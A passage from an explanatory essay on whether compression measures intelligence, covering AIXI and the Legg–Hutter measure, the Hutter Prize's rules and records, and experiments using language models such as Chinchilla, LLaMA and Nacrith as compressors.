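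A defender of the identity claim could reply that the twin is just as intelligent as AIXI and the measure underrates it. Alexander and Hutter (2021) take this reply seriously in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They let rewards run from −1 to 1 and prove that, on suitable reference machines, an agent that treats rewards as punishments and vice versa gets the negative of the original agent's score. Taking the absolute value would make the two scores equal. They compare the twin to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting them all right. In their view, the ordinary score measures performance, the absolute value measures the ability to push reward consistently in either direction, and both are legitimate. They note that the absolute value fits better with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that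 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

This solves the problem for the twin, but not for every good compressor. Alexander and Hutter also prove that an agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards scores exactly 0 on these machines. Whatever it gains in one environment, it loses in a mirror-image environment of the same complexity, so the absolute value of its score is also 0. An agent that runs Solomonoff's predictor on everything it observes but always presses the same button would therefore score 0, even though no agent would compress its observations better in the long run by more than a fixed number of bits. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats a score of 0 for agents that ignore reward as a reasonable requirement for any measure of intelligence.

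Calling the button-presser brilliant but idle means giving up Legg and Hutter's definition, and with it the theory that was supposed to make the identity claim rigorous. People do sometimes use "intelligent" this way, about a clever person who never does anything.

### What Hutter claimed

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combines decision theory, which covers how to act when one knows the probabilities, with Solomonoff's theory, which covers how to predict when one doesn't. Hutter offers "strong arguments" that the resulting agent, AIXI, behaves optimally in any computable environment. Twelve years later, he still described the evidence that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent as arguments supported by partial proofs. His claim differs from the popular reading that he proved optimal behaviour to be compression,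 which is encouraged by Mahoney's summary that the best policy is to bet on the shortest program.

AIXI also takes longer programs into account, not just the shortest. Suppose that in the longer greenhouse program, B, opening the valve also floods the building, and the reward is −10. An agent that used only the shortest program, A, would open the valve. AIXI would give the flood a 20% chance, calculate an expected reward of −1.2 for opening the valve, and leave it shut.

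The gloss also leaves out utility. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ lists "compression and utility maximization" as the two key concepts in Hutter's definition of intelligence. The wrecker and the gardener show why utility can't be left out, since they have the same compressor and differ only in what they maximise.

Choosing well is a hard problem of its own for any agent with limited computing power. This weakens a better argument for putting compression first, which is that the planner looks trivial because it only searches through possible futures, while all the learning is in the predictor. In chess, the rules fit on a page and specify exactly how each move changes the board, yet people spend years learning which move to make. Hutter himself observes that perfect chess would become trivial with unlimited computation.

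### Uncomputability and the bounded versions

No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact Legg–Hutter score, because both depend on the uncomputable quantities behind Solomonoff's predictor. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence meets this standard, but mathematicians keep the definition and look for better tests. This seems a fair defence of the concept, but any actual measurement of intelligence will be an approximation, which could have biases the definition lacks.

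Hutter also devised a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per cycle. He argues that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But its computing time grows in proportion to t · 2^l. Even with l = 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is more than 10^30. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is still intractable.

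MC-AIXI-CTW is a cruder approximation that did run. It replaces Solomonoff's mixture with context tree weighting, a data compression method that predicts each symbol from the ones just before it, and replaces the exhaustive planner with a search that samples possible futures, as Go programs of the time did. In experiments that Hutter reviewed in 2012, the same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are very small problems by current standards, but the program, like the ideal agent, needed a planner as well as a compressor.

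### How much depends on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to Kolmogorov complexity, so Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. But Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave badly forever.

Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. One can take any computable way of behaving, however foolish, as the dogma, and choose a reference machine that puts a large weight on an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the dogma but gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the dogma as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never finds out whether hell exists, because while it obeys, the environment with hell looks exactly like a normal one.

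A passive predictor can't get stuck like this because its guesses don't affect the data it receives, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but following the dogma gives the right answer only every third time, so AIXI does worse than random guessing. Its internal forecasts may be excellent, but it gives wrong answers because it expects punishment for giving the right ones. An AIXI that considered only its next reward would escape, since it would ignore the threat of later punishment.

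The dogmatic prior has little effect on compression. If the agent follows the dogma whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so, Leike and Hutter's construction gives the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/2,000 within the dogmatic one. The dogmatic mixture's code for any record is therefore at most 11 bits longer than the ordinary mixture's, because log2 2,000 is about 11. Two agents can thus have the same reward and compress a lifetime of data to within 11 bits of each other, while one of them keeps following the dogma even when that earns it very little reward. So besides serving opposite goals, as the reversed reward showed, a good compressor can serve one goal very badly.

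The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem. Leike and Hutter prove that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on a given reference machine, and that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on some other machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result about dogmatic priors to sets of environments that don't include the mixture itself.

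One remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But it sometimes has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also questionable, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter much.

Another remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines, which would presumably exclude one built around a dogma. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require the machine to have a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose that standard.

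Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine may be an advantage. There are many kinds of intelligence, and a reference machine on which chess-like environments have short programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. This is useful for someone who already knows what they want to measure, but less useful for settling what intelligence is through mathematics alone, because the choice of machine determines part of the answer.

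### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no short computer program can predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, even though Solomonoff's predictor takes only one line to write down.

His proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when given the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of what it guesses when given the bits so far. The predictor therefore gets every bit wrong. The program that generates the sequence is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip each guess, so every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself.

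It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg shows that little more than n is enough. The lower bound holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and random guessing doesn't avoid it. He also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

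Simple predictors can still do well on some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will make no more mistakes once a sequence becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning. Legg's theorem concerns predictors that must learn all sequences up to some complexity, including those built to defeat them. It doesn't rule out a short learning program that does well on the data people care about, such as English text, though only experiments can show how well.

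## The Hutter Prize and text compression as a test of intelligence

Since 2006, Marcus Hutter has paid programmers to compress part of the English Wikipedia into fewer bytes than anyone had before. His contest, the Hutter Prize, shows how well short learning programs can compress ordinary text. It also applies the claim that compression measures intelligence, since Hutter treats the size of the compressed file as a score for intelligence. The main argument for using text comes from Matt Mahoney, who wrote the program that the first contestants had to beat.

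### Why text?

Mahoney's main argument is that a machine with the true probabilities of dialogue would pass the Turing test. If 60% of people say no when asked whether they like rain, the machine also says no 60% of the time. Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share these probabilities, and that the judge notices unlikely answers from others as reliably as he avoids giving them himself. A less attentive judge will miss some of the machine's odd answers, which only makes the test easier to pass.

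The argument depends more heavily on the machine having the right probabilities for every string, including rare ones. The size of a compressed file only shows how good the probabilities are on average. Suppose one character in 10,000 is in the kind of passage a judge would ask about, and a compressor uses three bits too many on each of those characters. In a file of a billion characters, this adds 37,500 bytes, or about 0.03% of the current record size in Hutter's contest. Such a compressor could look nearly perfect and still fail the Turing test within minutes. The contest file is also an encyclopedia, which contains little conversation.

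Mahoney's argument about other language tasks holds even if the model is imperfect. A speech recogniser may receive a sound that fits "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" about equally well. It chooses by multiplying how well each phrase fits the sound by how probable the phrase is in English. If the first phrase is a million times more probable, its score will be about a million times higher. Programs that translate or read scanned pages can use the same calculation, so a better model of text improves all of them. This is a good reason to accept the measure claim for work with language, though Mahoney excludes vision and robotics.

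### The rules of the contest

The contest file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. Hutter began with the first 100 million bytes and a fund of €50,000, and multiplied both by ten in 2020. Under the Hutter Prize rules, a contestant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. The archive must rebuild the file exactly, without a network connection or any outside data.

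The award is

Z × (L − S) / L,

where Z is the fund of €500,000, L is the previous record and S is the new total size. Someone who halved the record would get €250,000. The smallest improvement that earns anything is 1%, worth €5,000. Awards do not reduce the fund, so €500,000 sets the rate of payment and is not a sum that Hutter will eventually have paid out.

S includes the compressor and the archive, which contains the decompressor. Counting the decompressor stops contestants from hiding the whole text in it and discourages smaller versions of that trick. Hutter mentions an older compressor, PAQ8H, that came with 800 kB of ready-made word tokens, which gave it an advantage over a program that had to learn its vocabulary from the file. Because the compressor also counts, a table of words that both programs need adds two or three times its size to S. Contestants therefore do better to write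 a short program that builds the table from enwik9.

Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. This comes to about 49 hours on a single processor core of one of the contest's test laptops.

### The records

The Hutter Prize page lists these records for enwik9:

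| Date | Winner | Program | Total size in bytes | Improvement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 116,673,681 | – | none (starting record) |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | €6,911 |
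| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | €7,950 |

Hutter's FAQ lists the 2021 award as €8,260 instead of €9,000. Both figures are higher than the formula alone would give, because Hutter had temporarily relaxed the target after nobody beat it for nearly a year.

The September 2024 award seems to be the latest. As of April 2026, the prize page still listed fx2-cmix as the record and required new entries to total less than 109,685,197 bytes. A newer entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix, but the *cmix-obias* page lists no total size or award. Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries but announces no new winner.

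Mahoney's standard for success is to compress the text as well as a person can predict it. Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. For a billion characters, that is between 75 and 163 MB. The record of 111 MB, or 0.89 bits per character, falls near the middle of this range, so Shannon's estimate is too wide to show whether the winners predict text better than people do.

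Mahoney estimated human performance at about 1 bit per character, plus a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation. By that standard, the winners passed human level long ago. But Shannon's subjects guessed ordinary prose, and about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and formatting code, much of which is easy for a machine to predict. When Mahoney wrote in 2006, nobody had measured how well people predict this file. If the winners have passed human level on it, that counts against the Turing-test argument as applied to the contest, because fx2-cmix cannot converse.

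### What the winning programs do

*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) combines the predictions of 461 small models. Each predicts the next bit from a different kind of evidence, such as the last few letters or the words so far in the sentence. The program then mixes the predictions into one probability and passes it to an arithmetic coder.

A common way to mix the models' predictions is to convert each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), multiply each result by its model's weight, add them up, and convert the total back to a probability. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.8 that the next bit is a 1 and has a weight of 1, while another gives 0.6 and has a weight of 0.5. The total is 1.386 + 0.203 = 1.589, which converts to a probability of 0.83. If the bit is a 1, the program raises both weights, and raises the first by more because that model gave the 1 a higher probability. As it goes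 through the file, the program learns how much weight to give each model in different circumstances.

Much of the other work is preparing the text. fx2-cmix uses a dictionary of 44,515 words and puts similar articles next to each other. After an article about one river, the models give words such as "tributary" a higher probability, so those words take fewer bits to encode in an article about another river. *Re: HKCP Time* (Mahoney, 2021) explains that Margaritov's starlit had already used both methods. Orav and Knoll looked for a better order by using an outside neural network to convert each article into 1,024 numbers representing its content. They reduced these to one number per article, sorted and grouped the articles by it, and moved some types of page to the end by hand.

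### Understanding or tuning?

Hutter thinks maximal compression requires understanding. His Hutter Prize FAQ includes a passage about HTML with 12 words missing. A reader who knows no English could guess from repetition that two of the gaps before "documents" are "HTML" and "XML". Another gap comes before "types" and a list of two items, so filling it takes some idea of counting. Others require grammar or familiarity with markup languages. The more of this knowledge a program has, the fewer bits it needs to encode the missing words.

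This shows that understanding would help, but a program can also save bits in other ways. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, says we don't know whether the winning systems are learning syntax, semantics or only formatting. He argues that a model of deep meaning, such as how a discourse fits together, takes up more space than it saves. enwik9 has plenty of formatting to exploit. *About the Test Data* describes a long stretch in the middle where the articles are all around 3,000 bytes long and repeat one another at that interval.

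The changes in fx2-cmix include some of each. Orav and Knoll programmed it to recognise lists, links, templates and mathematical markup. They also added word types such as articles and conjunctions, which they report led to large improvements. The word types are real knowledge of grammar, but Orav and Knoll already had that knowledge and wrote it into the program. The order of the articles depends on a neural network's grasp of their topics, but only the finished order has to fit into the submission, so the contest doesn't count the network's size. Some of the gain therefore came from understanding that the submitted program doesn't have.

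The prize's rules explicitly allow a program to work on enwik9 and fail on everything else. Hutter defends this by arguing that major progress will come from programs that learn rules from the text, and that such programs will compress other texts well too. He adds that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to it means tuning it towards human performance. This argument is more convincing for large improvements than for the 1% to 2% improvements that have won. A 1% improvement saves about 1.1 MB, and better handling of tables and links might be enough to achieve that.

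Tuning to one file can't explain most of the compression, though. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gzip reduces enwik9 to about 323 MB. The general-purpose compressor cmix, from which fx2-cmix descends, reduces it to 108 MB, but uses more time and memory than Hutter's rules allow. Running the winners on text their developers had never seen would test whether tuning explains the last few per cent, but fx2-cmix produces an archive only for enwik9.

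### Lossless or lossy compression

People usually remember the gist of a text, not its exact words, and can restate it in other words. This is a form of lossy compression, and it may seem closer to intelligence than reproducing every comma. Mahoney agrees that a program able to do it would be a powerful demonstration of AI. He objects to using it as a test because people would have to judge whether each restatement was good enough, whereas a computer can check a lossless copy instantly. He also thinks it would save little space. If a sentence has 1,000 equivalent wordings, not recording which one was used saves log2 1,000, or about ten bits.

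At the current record, a sentence of 100 characters takes about 89 bits. If Mahoney's figure of ten bits were typical, the choice of wording would account for about a ninth of the file. A contestant needs an improvement of only 1%, so someone could win by predicting Wikipedia's style more accurately without predicting its facts any better.

Critics also say that lossless compressors waste effort on typing errors and other noise. Hutter replies that enwik9 contains few errors and that every contestant has to encode the same ones. Anyone with a good lossy compressor can enter by adding a table of corrections. He also doubts that anyone can say in advance what is noise. Keyboards in some countries swap y and z, so a typing error may be a clue to where the author lives, which may be related to the article's subject. A program that used this connection would save bits, while a lossy compressor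 that corrected the spelling would lose it.

These replies show that lossless scoring is fair and hard to cheat. But the total size combines the bytes a program saves on meaning with those it saves on wording, so a better score could come from either.

### Does the charge for size exclude modern AI?

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, praises counting program size in the score as an elegant defence against memorisation. But AI has improved mainly through large models trained on large amounts of text, and Gwern argues that this rule almost automatically excludes such models. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. The extra terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the larger model makes up for its size only after compressing about 800 terabytes of text. On enwik9, it would save only 1.25 MB.

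No model whose stored parameters take up more than 111 MB could beat the current record, even if it predicted the whole of enwik9 perfectly. At two bytes per parameter, the limit is about 55 million parameters. This excludes systems such as Nacrith (Tacconelli, 2026), which uses a pretrained language model to reduce the first 100 MB of enwik9 to 11.7 MB, compared with 14.6 MB for cmix. The model's parameters take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the text. The model may also have seen Wikipedia in training, although Tacconelli found that Nacrith compressed a document published after the training ended even better, to 0.72 bits per byte.

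Hutter's answer is online coding, which lets a contestant submit the short training code without the trained parameters. The network can then be any size that fits the memory and time limits. Fabrice Bellard's nncp works this way, using a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It ranks first in Mahoney's benchmark, which has no such limits. Gwern takes nncp's success as a sign that compression contests move towards modern machine learning once the limits are relaxed.

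The total for nncp, 107.3 MB, is less than 1% below that of cmix. A Transformer that learns only from enwik9 seems to have a small advantage over hundreds of simple models, while Nacrith's earlier training is associated with a saving of about 20% over cmix on the smaller file. Online coding lets large networks compete, but without what they could have learned elsewhere. Hutter accepts this because he thinks Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a clever program to extract. If it doesn't, he says, the contest should use more text. His prize measures how well a short program learns from a gigabyte of text rather than how well a system uses what it already knows.

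Hutter's main argument for the limits on computing power is cost. If 5,000 contestants each had to spend €100 on more memory, they would together spend as much as the entire fund. One of the most successful contestants had to cycle seven or eight kilometres to a computer with 512 MB of memory. Hutter also wants to reward new ideas, and thinks graphics processors disadvantage ideas that don't suit them. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, similarly argues that advances made on a single ordinary processor will apply whatever hardware the industry favours. Gwern replies that in 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from supplying researchers with convenient test files.

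Gwern proposes to stop counting program size in the score and instead have programs predict text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would train on any text they liked, including the current Wikipedia, and submit a finished program. The organisers would later run it with a fixed amount of computing power and score its predictions of the next month's or year's edits. Contestants couldn't hide the answers in the program because they wouldn't know them. Hutter objects to ordinary test sets because one can never be sure they haven't leaked, and future text largely avoids this problem.

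Each program would also receive the reigning champion's predictions. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 1/8, that word takes three bits to encode. A challenger that gives it 1/4 needs only two, so it contributes one bit of new information. A challenger that copied the champion would score zero, which would encourage contestants to look for what the best system still gets wrong. But the score would be a poor measure of intelligence, because a system equal to the champion in every respect would also score zero.

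## Language models as compressors: what the experiments show

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the program, which excludes nearly all large language models, so its results don't show how well they compress. Since 2023, researchers have measured this directly by connecting a trained model to an arithmetic coder. Some tested whether a model trained on text could also compress pictures and sound, and others tested whether the models that compress best also score highest on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

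### Text models on pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues prepared three files of one gigabyte each. The first was enwik9, the Wikipedia extract from the Hutter Prize. The second contained greyscale patches, 32 pixels by 64, from photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The third contained speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The team cut each file into pieces of 2,048 bytes because language models can only take in a short stretch of data at a time. The models compressed each piece without access to the ones before it.

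The main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, in versions with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Delétang and colleagues also trained much smaller Transformers on the first 100 MB of enwik9. For comparison, they ran gzip, the stronger general-purpose program LZMA2, and PNG and FLAC, common lossless formats for images and sound. These four compressed each file whole. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, first without counting the model's parameters and then including them.

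| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, parameters counted | Images, parameters counted | Speech, parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
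| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 | 262.2 | 224.9 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 | 1,454.7 | 1,423.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

When the compressed size doesn't include the model's parameters, the largest Chinchilla does best on all three files. The paper's abstract reports even better figures for Chinchilla than the table does, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, Chinchilla beats PNG, at 58.5%, and FLAC, at 30.3% for 2,048-byte pieces.

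Chinchilla's developers trained it on websites, books, code and Wikipedia, not on images or sound. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that some pictures or recordings were in the training data as text. The model therefore has to pick up the regularities of a picture from the piece it is compressing. In a photograph, most pixels are about as bright as their neighbours. After a few rows, a model can give higher probabilities to brightness values close to those of neighbouring pixels, so later pixels take fewer bits. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to its input while its parameters stay the same. Compression generally improved over the course of a piece, which fits this explanation.

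The small Transformers could not do this. The one with 3.2 million parameters reduced enwik9 to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the speech file, about the same result as on random bytes. So a system can be good at compressing Wikipedia and useless on other kinds of data. Chinchilla was much larger than these models and was trained on more varied text, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made it more general.

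Beating PNG and FLAC is less impressive than it sounds. PNG normally compresses whole pictures, but here it compressed small greyscale patches. FLAC compressed speech that Delétang and colleagues had already reduced from two bytes per sample to one. Even LZMA2, which isn't designed for images or sound, did slightly better than both formats on these files. The results show that a text model can compete with ordinary compressors on unfamiliar kinds of data, but not that it can match the best compressors for images or audio.

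Chinchilla was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only text. Delétang and colleagues therefore turned each byte of image or sound into one of 128 characters by removing its last bit, and stored the removed bits uncompressed, without using the model to predict them. Those bits are one-eighth of the original file, so they account for 12.5 percentage points of both the 48.0% for images and the 21.0% for speech.

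The result for text is harder to interpret because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised some of the test text. Delétang and colleagues also had several compressors continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords. gzip produced strings of random-looking letters, while Chinchilla produced fluent sentences. The real article went on to say that a certain kind of peer keeps their seat without an election. Two of the three continuations from the largest Chinchilla were about which title the peer would use, and the third was about choosing to sit as a life peer instead of a hereditary one. The model therefore doesn't seem to have memorised this passage, though one passage is only a small clue about the rest.

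### Counting the parameters

The ranking changes when the compressed size includes the model's parameters. Of the compressors in the table, the small Transformer then does best on text, at 17.7% of the original size, and LZMA2 does best on images and speech.

A large model can save more space than its parameters take up if it compresses enough data. On text, the largest Chinchilla saves 147 MB per gigabyte compared with LZMA2, so it would need to compress about 950 GB of similar text to offset its 140 GB of parameters. The same calculation gives about 1,400 GB for the image patches and 1,600 GB for speech. One copy of the model can compress all three types of data, so a user with a mix would need less of each. Delétang and colleagues couldn't test files that large, so they trained Transformers of different sizes and found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which the extra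 parameters take up more space than they save.

When compression is used to measure intelligence, it seems better not to count a model's parameters in the compressed size, much as an exam doesn't deduct marks for years of schooling. Counting them would rank a small Transformer that compresses only Wikipedia well above Chinchilla. The ranking would reverse if the test file were a few terabytes longer, although neither model had changed.

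But if the parameters don't count, a model that has memorised the test file will appear to predict it well. The prize's size rule was meant to prevent this.

### Testing on new text

The obvious way to avoid this is to test models on text newer than their training data. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two cases using LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters. It illustrates the method with the phrase "My first attempt at writing a book". After "My first attempt at", the model ranks possible next words by probability, perhaps with "reading" first and "writing" second. The compressor could store just the correct word's position in that list. With a good model, most positions would be zero, meaning the top of the list, so they would be easy to compress. Arithmetic coding compresses the text further because it uses the probabilities themselves.

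On Wikipedia text reduced to lowercase letters and spaces, LLaMA with arithmetic coding needed 0.71 bits per character. The best earlier result Valmeekam and colleagues found was 1.2 bits, but that was for the full 100 MB collection, and they only had the resources to run LLaMA on a small part of it. They suspected that LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia, so they also tested a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, after the model came out. The book needed 0.84 bits per character, about 19% more.

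Some of that gap may come from memorised Wikipedia text, but a book and an encyclopedia also differ in how predictable they are. Even within the Wikipedia sample, one stretch of 100,000 tokens came to about 0.67 bits per character and another to 0.75. The model's training data may also have included some of the book's text, because Project Gutenberg mostly republishes old books, which could already have been online elsewhere.

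The difference between 0.71 and 0.84 also matters for estimating the entropy of English. A model's average code length can't be lower than the entropy of the source, so every good compressor gives an upper limit on that entropy. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King put the limit at 1.3 bits per character, and Valmeekam and colleagues present their results as a much lower one. Such a limit is valid only if the model is predicting the text, not recalling it. A model that had memorised a book could encode it in almost no bits, which wouldn't help estimate the entropy of English, so 0.84 is the safer figure.

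*Llamazip*, by Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, suggests that memorisation affects code length enough for a document's compressed size to help identify whether it was in a model's training data. Tacconelli cites the paper for the finding that training documents compress significantly better than unseen ones. He accepts that this may have inflated his own compressor's results on the standard test files, since Wikipedia and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* were almost certainly in the training data of the language model used by the compressor, Nacrith.

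Tacconelli checked for memorisation by compressing a technical report on deprivation in England that the UK government published in October 2025, a year after the language model came out. Nacrith compressed the report even better than *Alice*, and Tacconelli concludes that memorisation is not the main reason for its good results. But the report may be easier to compress. Programs that begin with no knowledge of any text can help settle this, because they can't have memorised *Alice*.

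| Compressor | Begins with a trained language model? | *Alice*, bits per byte | Government report, bits per byte | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | No | 2.851 | 2.189 | 23% |
| cmix | No | 1.635 | 1.148 | 30% |
| ts_zip | Yes | 1.142 | 0.964 | 16% |
| Nacrith | Yes | 0.918 | 0.723 | 21% |

All four programs compressed the report better than *Alice*. The programs without a trained model improved slightly more than the others, as would happen if memorisation had helped the others with *Alice*. But the report is also more than twice as long, which helps cmix because it learns as it goes. Nacrith's file was 37% smaller than cmix's on the unseen text, so most of its advantage doesn't seem to come from having memorised the test. This is only one document, though, and its series had an earlier edition in 2019, so some of its standard wording may have been in the training data. Tacconelli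 calls for tests on a wider range of new text.

### What the file size measures

The advantage of a pretrained model is greatest on short texts. *NNCP v2* reports that Bellard's nncp, whose Transformer learns only from the file it compresses, beats cmix on the billion bytes of enwik9. On the 152,000 bytes of *Alice*, Tacconelli reports 3.96 bits per byte for nncp, far worse than gzip. The book is too short for the network to learn English from it. Nacrith's language model had learned English beforehand, so its score mostly reflects earlier learning, while nncp's reflects how fast it learns. Earlier learning and learning speed could both reasonably count as part of intelligence, and a single file size doesn't separate them.

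File size also depends on engineering that has little to do with the quality of the language model. Tacconelli measured this by adding Nacrith's parts one at a time and compressing the first megabyte of the Wikipedia extract. With only the language model and a basic arithmetic coder, the compressed text took 1.82 bits per byte. The coder divided its range into 65,536 steps and had to reserve at least one for each of the model's 49,152 tokens, so three quarters of the range went to tokens that were mostly very unlikely. This lengthened the encoding of each token by as much as two bits. A coder with about 16.8 million steps almost eliminated the waste and reduced the result to 1.30 bits per byte.

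Nacrith also keeps a running count of which tokens have followed which in the document. When these counts clearly favor one next token, it uses them in place of the language model. This and a small correction for the model's recurring errors brought the result down to 0.90. The compressed size halved with the same language model throughout. On the government report, another compressor built on that language model produced a file about a third larger than Nacrith's.

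Nacrith can compress any type of file, including programs and pictures, but it uses its language model only for the stretches of a file that look like text and passes the rest to LZMA or gzip. Its ability to handle every file type therefore isn't evidence that the language model is a general compressor.

Anyone comparing language models by compression should therefore add up the code lengths implied by each model's probabilities, under the same conditions for every model, rather than compare the compressed files that different programs produce.

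### Do better compressors get better scores?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues did this for 31 public language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek. They measured bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, so bits per token would not be comparable. They also gave every model 1,900 tokens of preceding text so that models with longer context windows wouldn't have an advantage.

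They used three collections of about 100 million characters or more and matched each with benchmarks in the same field, 12 in all:

- For knowledge and common sense, they used web pages, and benchmarks such as TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- For coding, they used recent code from GitHub, mostly Python, and three tests of writing Python programs.
- For mathematics, they used recent research papers, and four benchmarks from school word problems to competition problems.

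Across all three fields, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. It is negative because better compressors use fewer bits. A line fitted to the data predicted a model's average score with an error of about three percentage points, not much more than rewording a prompt can change a score. Within each field, the correlation was about −0.95. Single benchmarks were noisier, with −0.88 for HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which most models already scored above 80%, and −0.95 for TriviaQA.

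Leaked data could distort either half of the comparison. A model trained on the test texts would compress them too well, so Huang and colleagues collected the newest text they could find, from June to October 2023. This works for the older models, but Jamba and StarCoder2 came out in 2024 and could have trained on some of the same pages.

A model could also have trained on the benchmark questions. To check for this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar question usually contains a few surprising words, so if even these tokens have high probabilities, the model has probably seen the question before. The three Qwen models seemed to have trained on the practice questions for two mathematics benchmarks, and on the test questions for one of them. They also scored higher than their compression predicted, as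 one would expect if they had seen the questions. Huang and colleagues left them out when fitting the line for mathematics.

Removing points that lie off a line always makes the line fit better, but here there was independent evidence against the Qwen models. The case against the DeepSeek coding models was less clear. They also scored well above the line on two coding tests, and Huang and colleagues suspected they had been trained on private data resembling those tests, but had no reliable way to check. When a model scores much better than its compression predicts, the cause may be leaked questions or a real ability that compression doesn't measure, and the data don't always show which.

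### What the correlation can and cannot show

Huang and colleagues call the relation a "universal principle", which goes further than their evidence. All 31 models are language models trained to minimise cross-entropy on large amounts of overlapping internet text. More computing power and better data improve both a model's compression and its scores. This could explain the correlation, just as age explains why schoolchildren with larger shoes read better. Compression would then be a good indicator of ability even if it didn't produce it.

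The 31 models also amount to fewer than 31 independent cases. Only the 19 general-purpose models were given all the tests, so the overall correlation of −0.93 is based on at most 19 models. Seven of those are versions of Llama, which have much in common.

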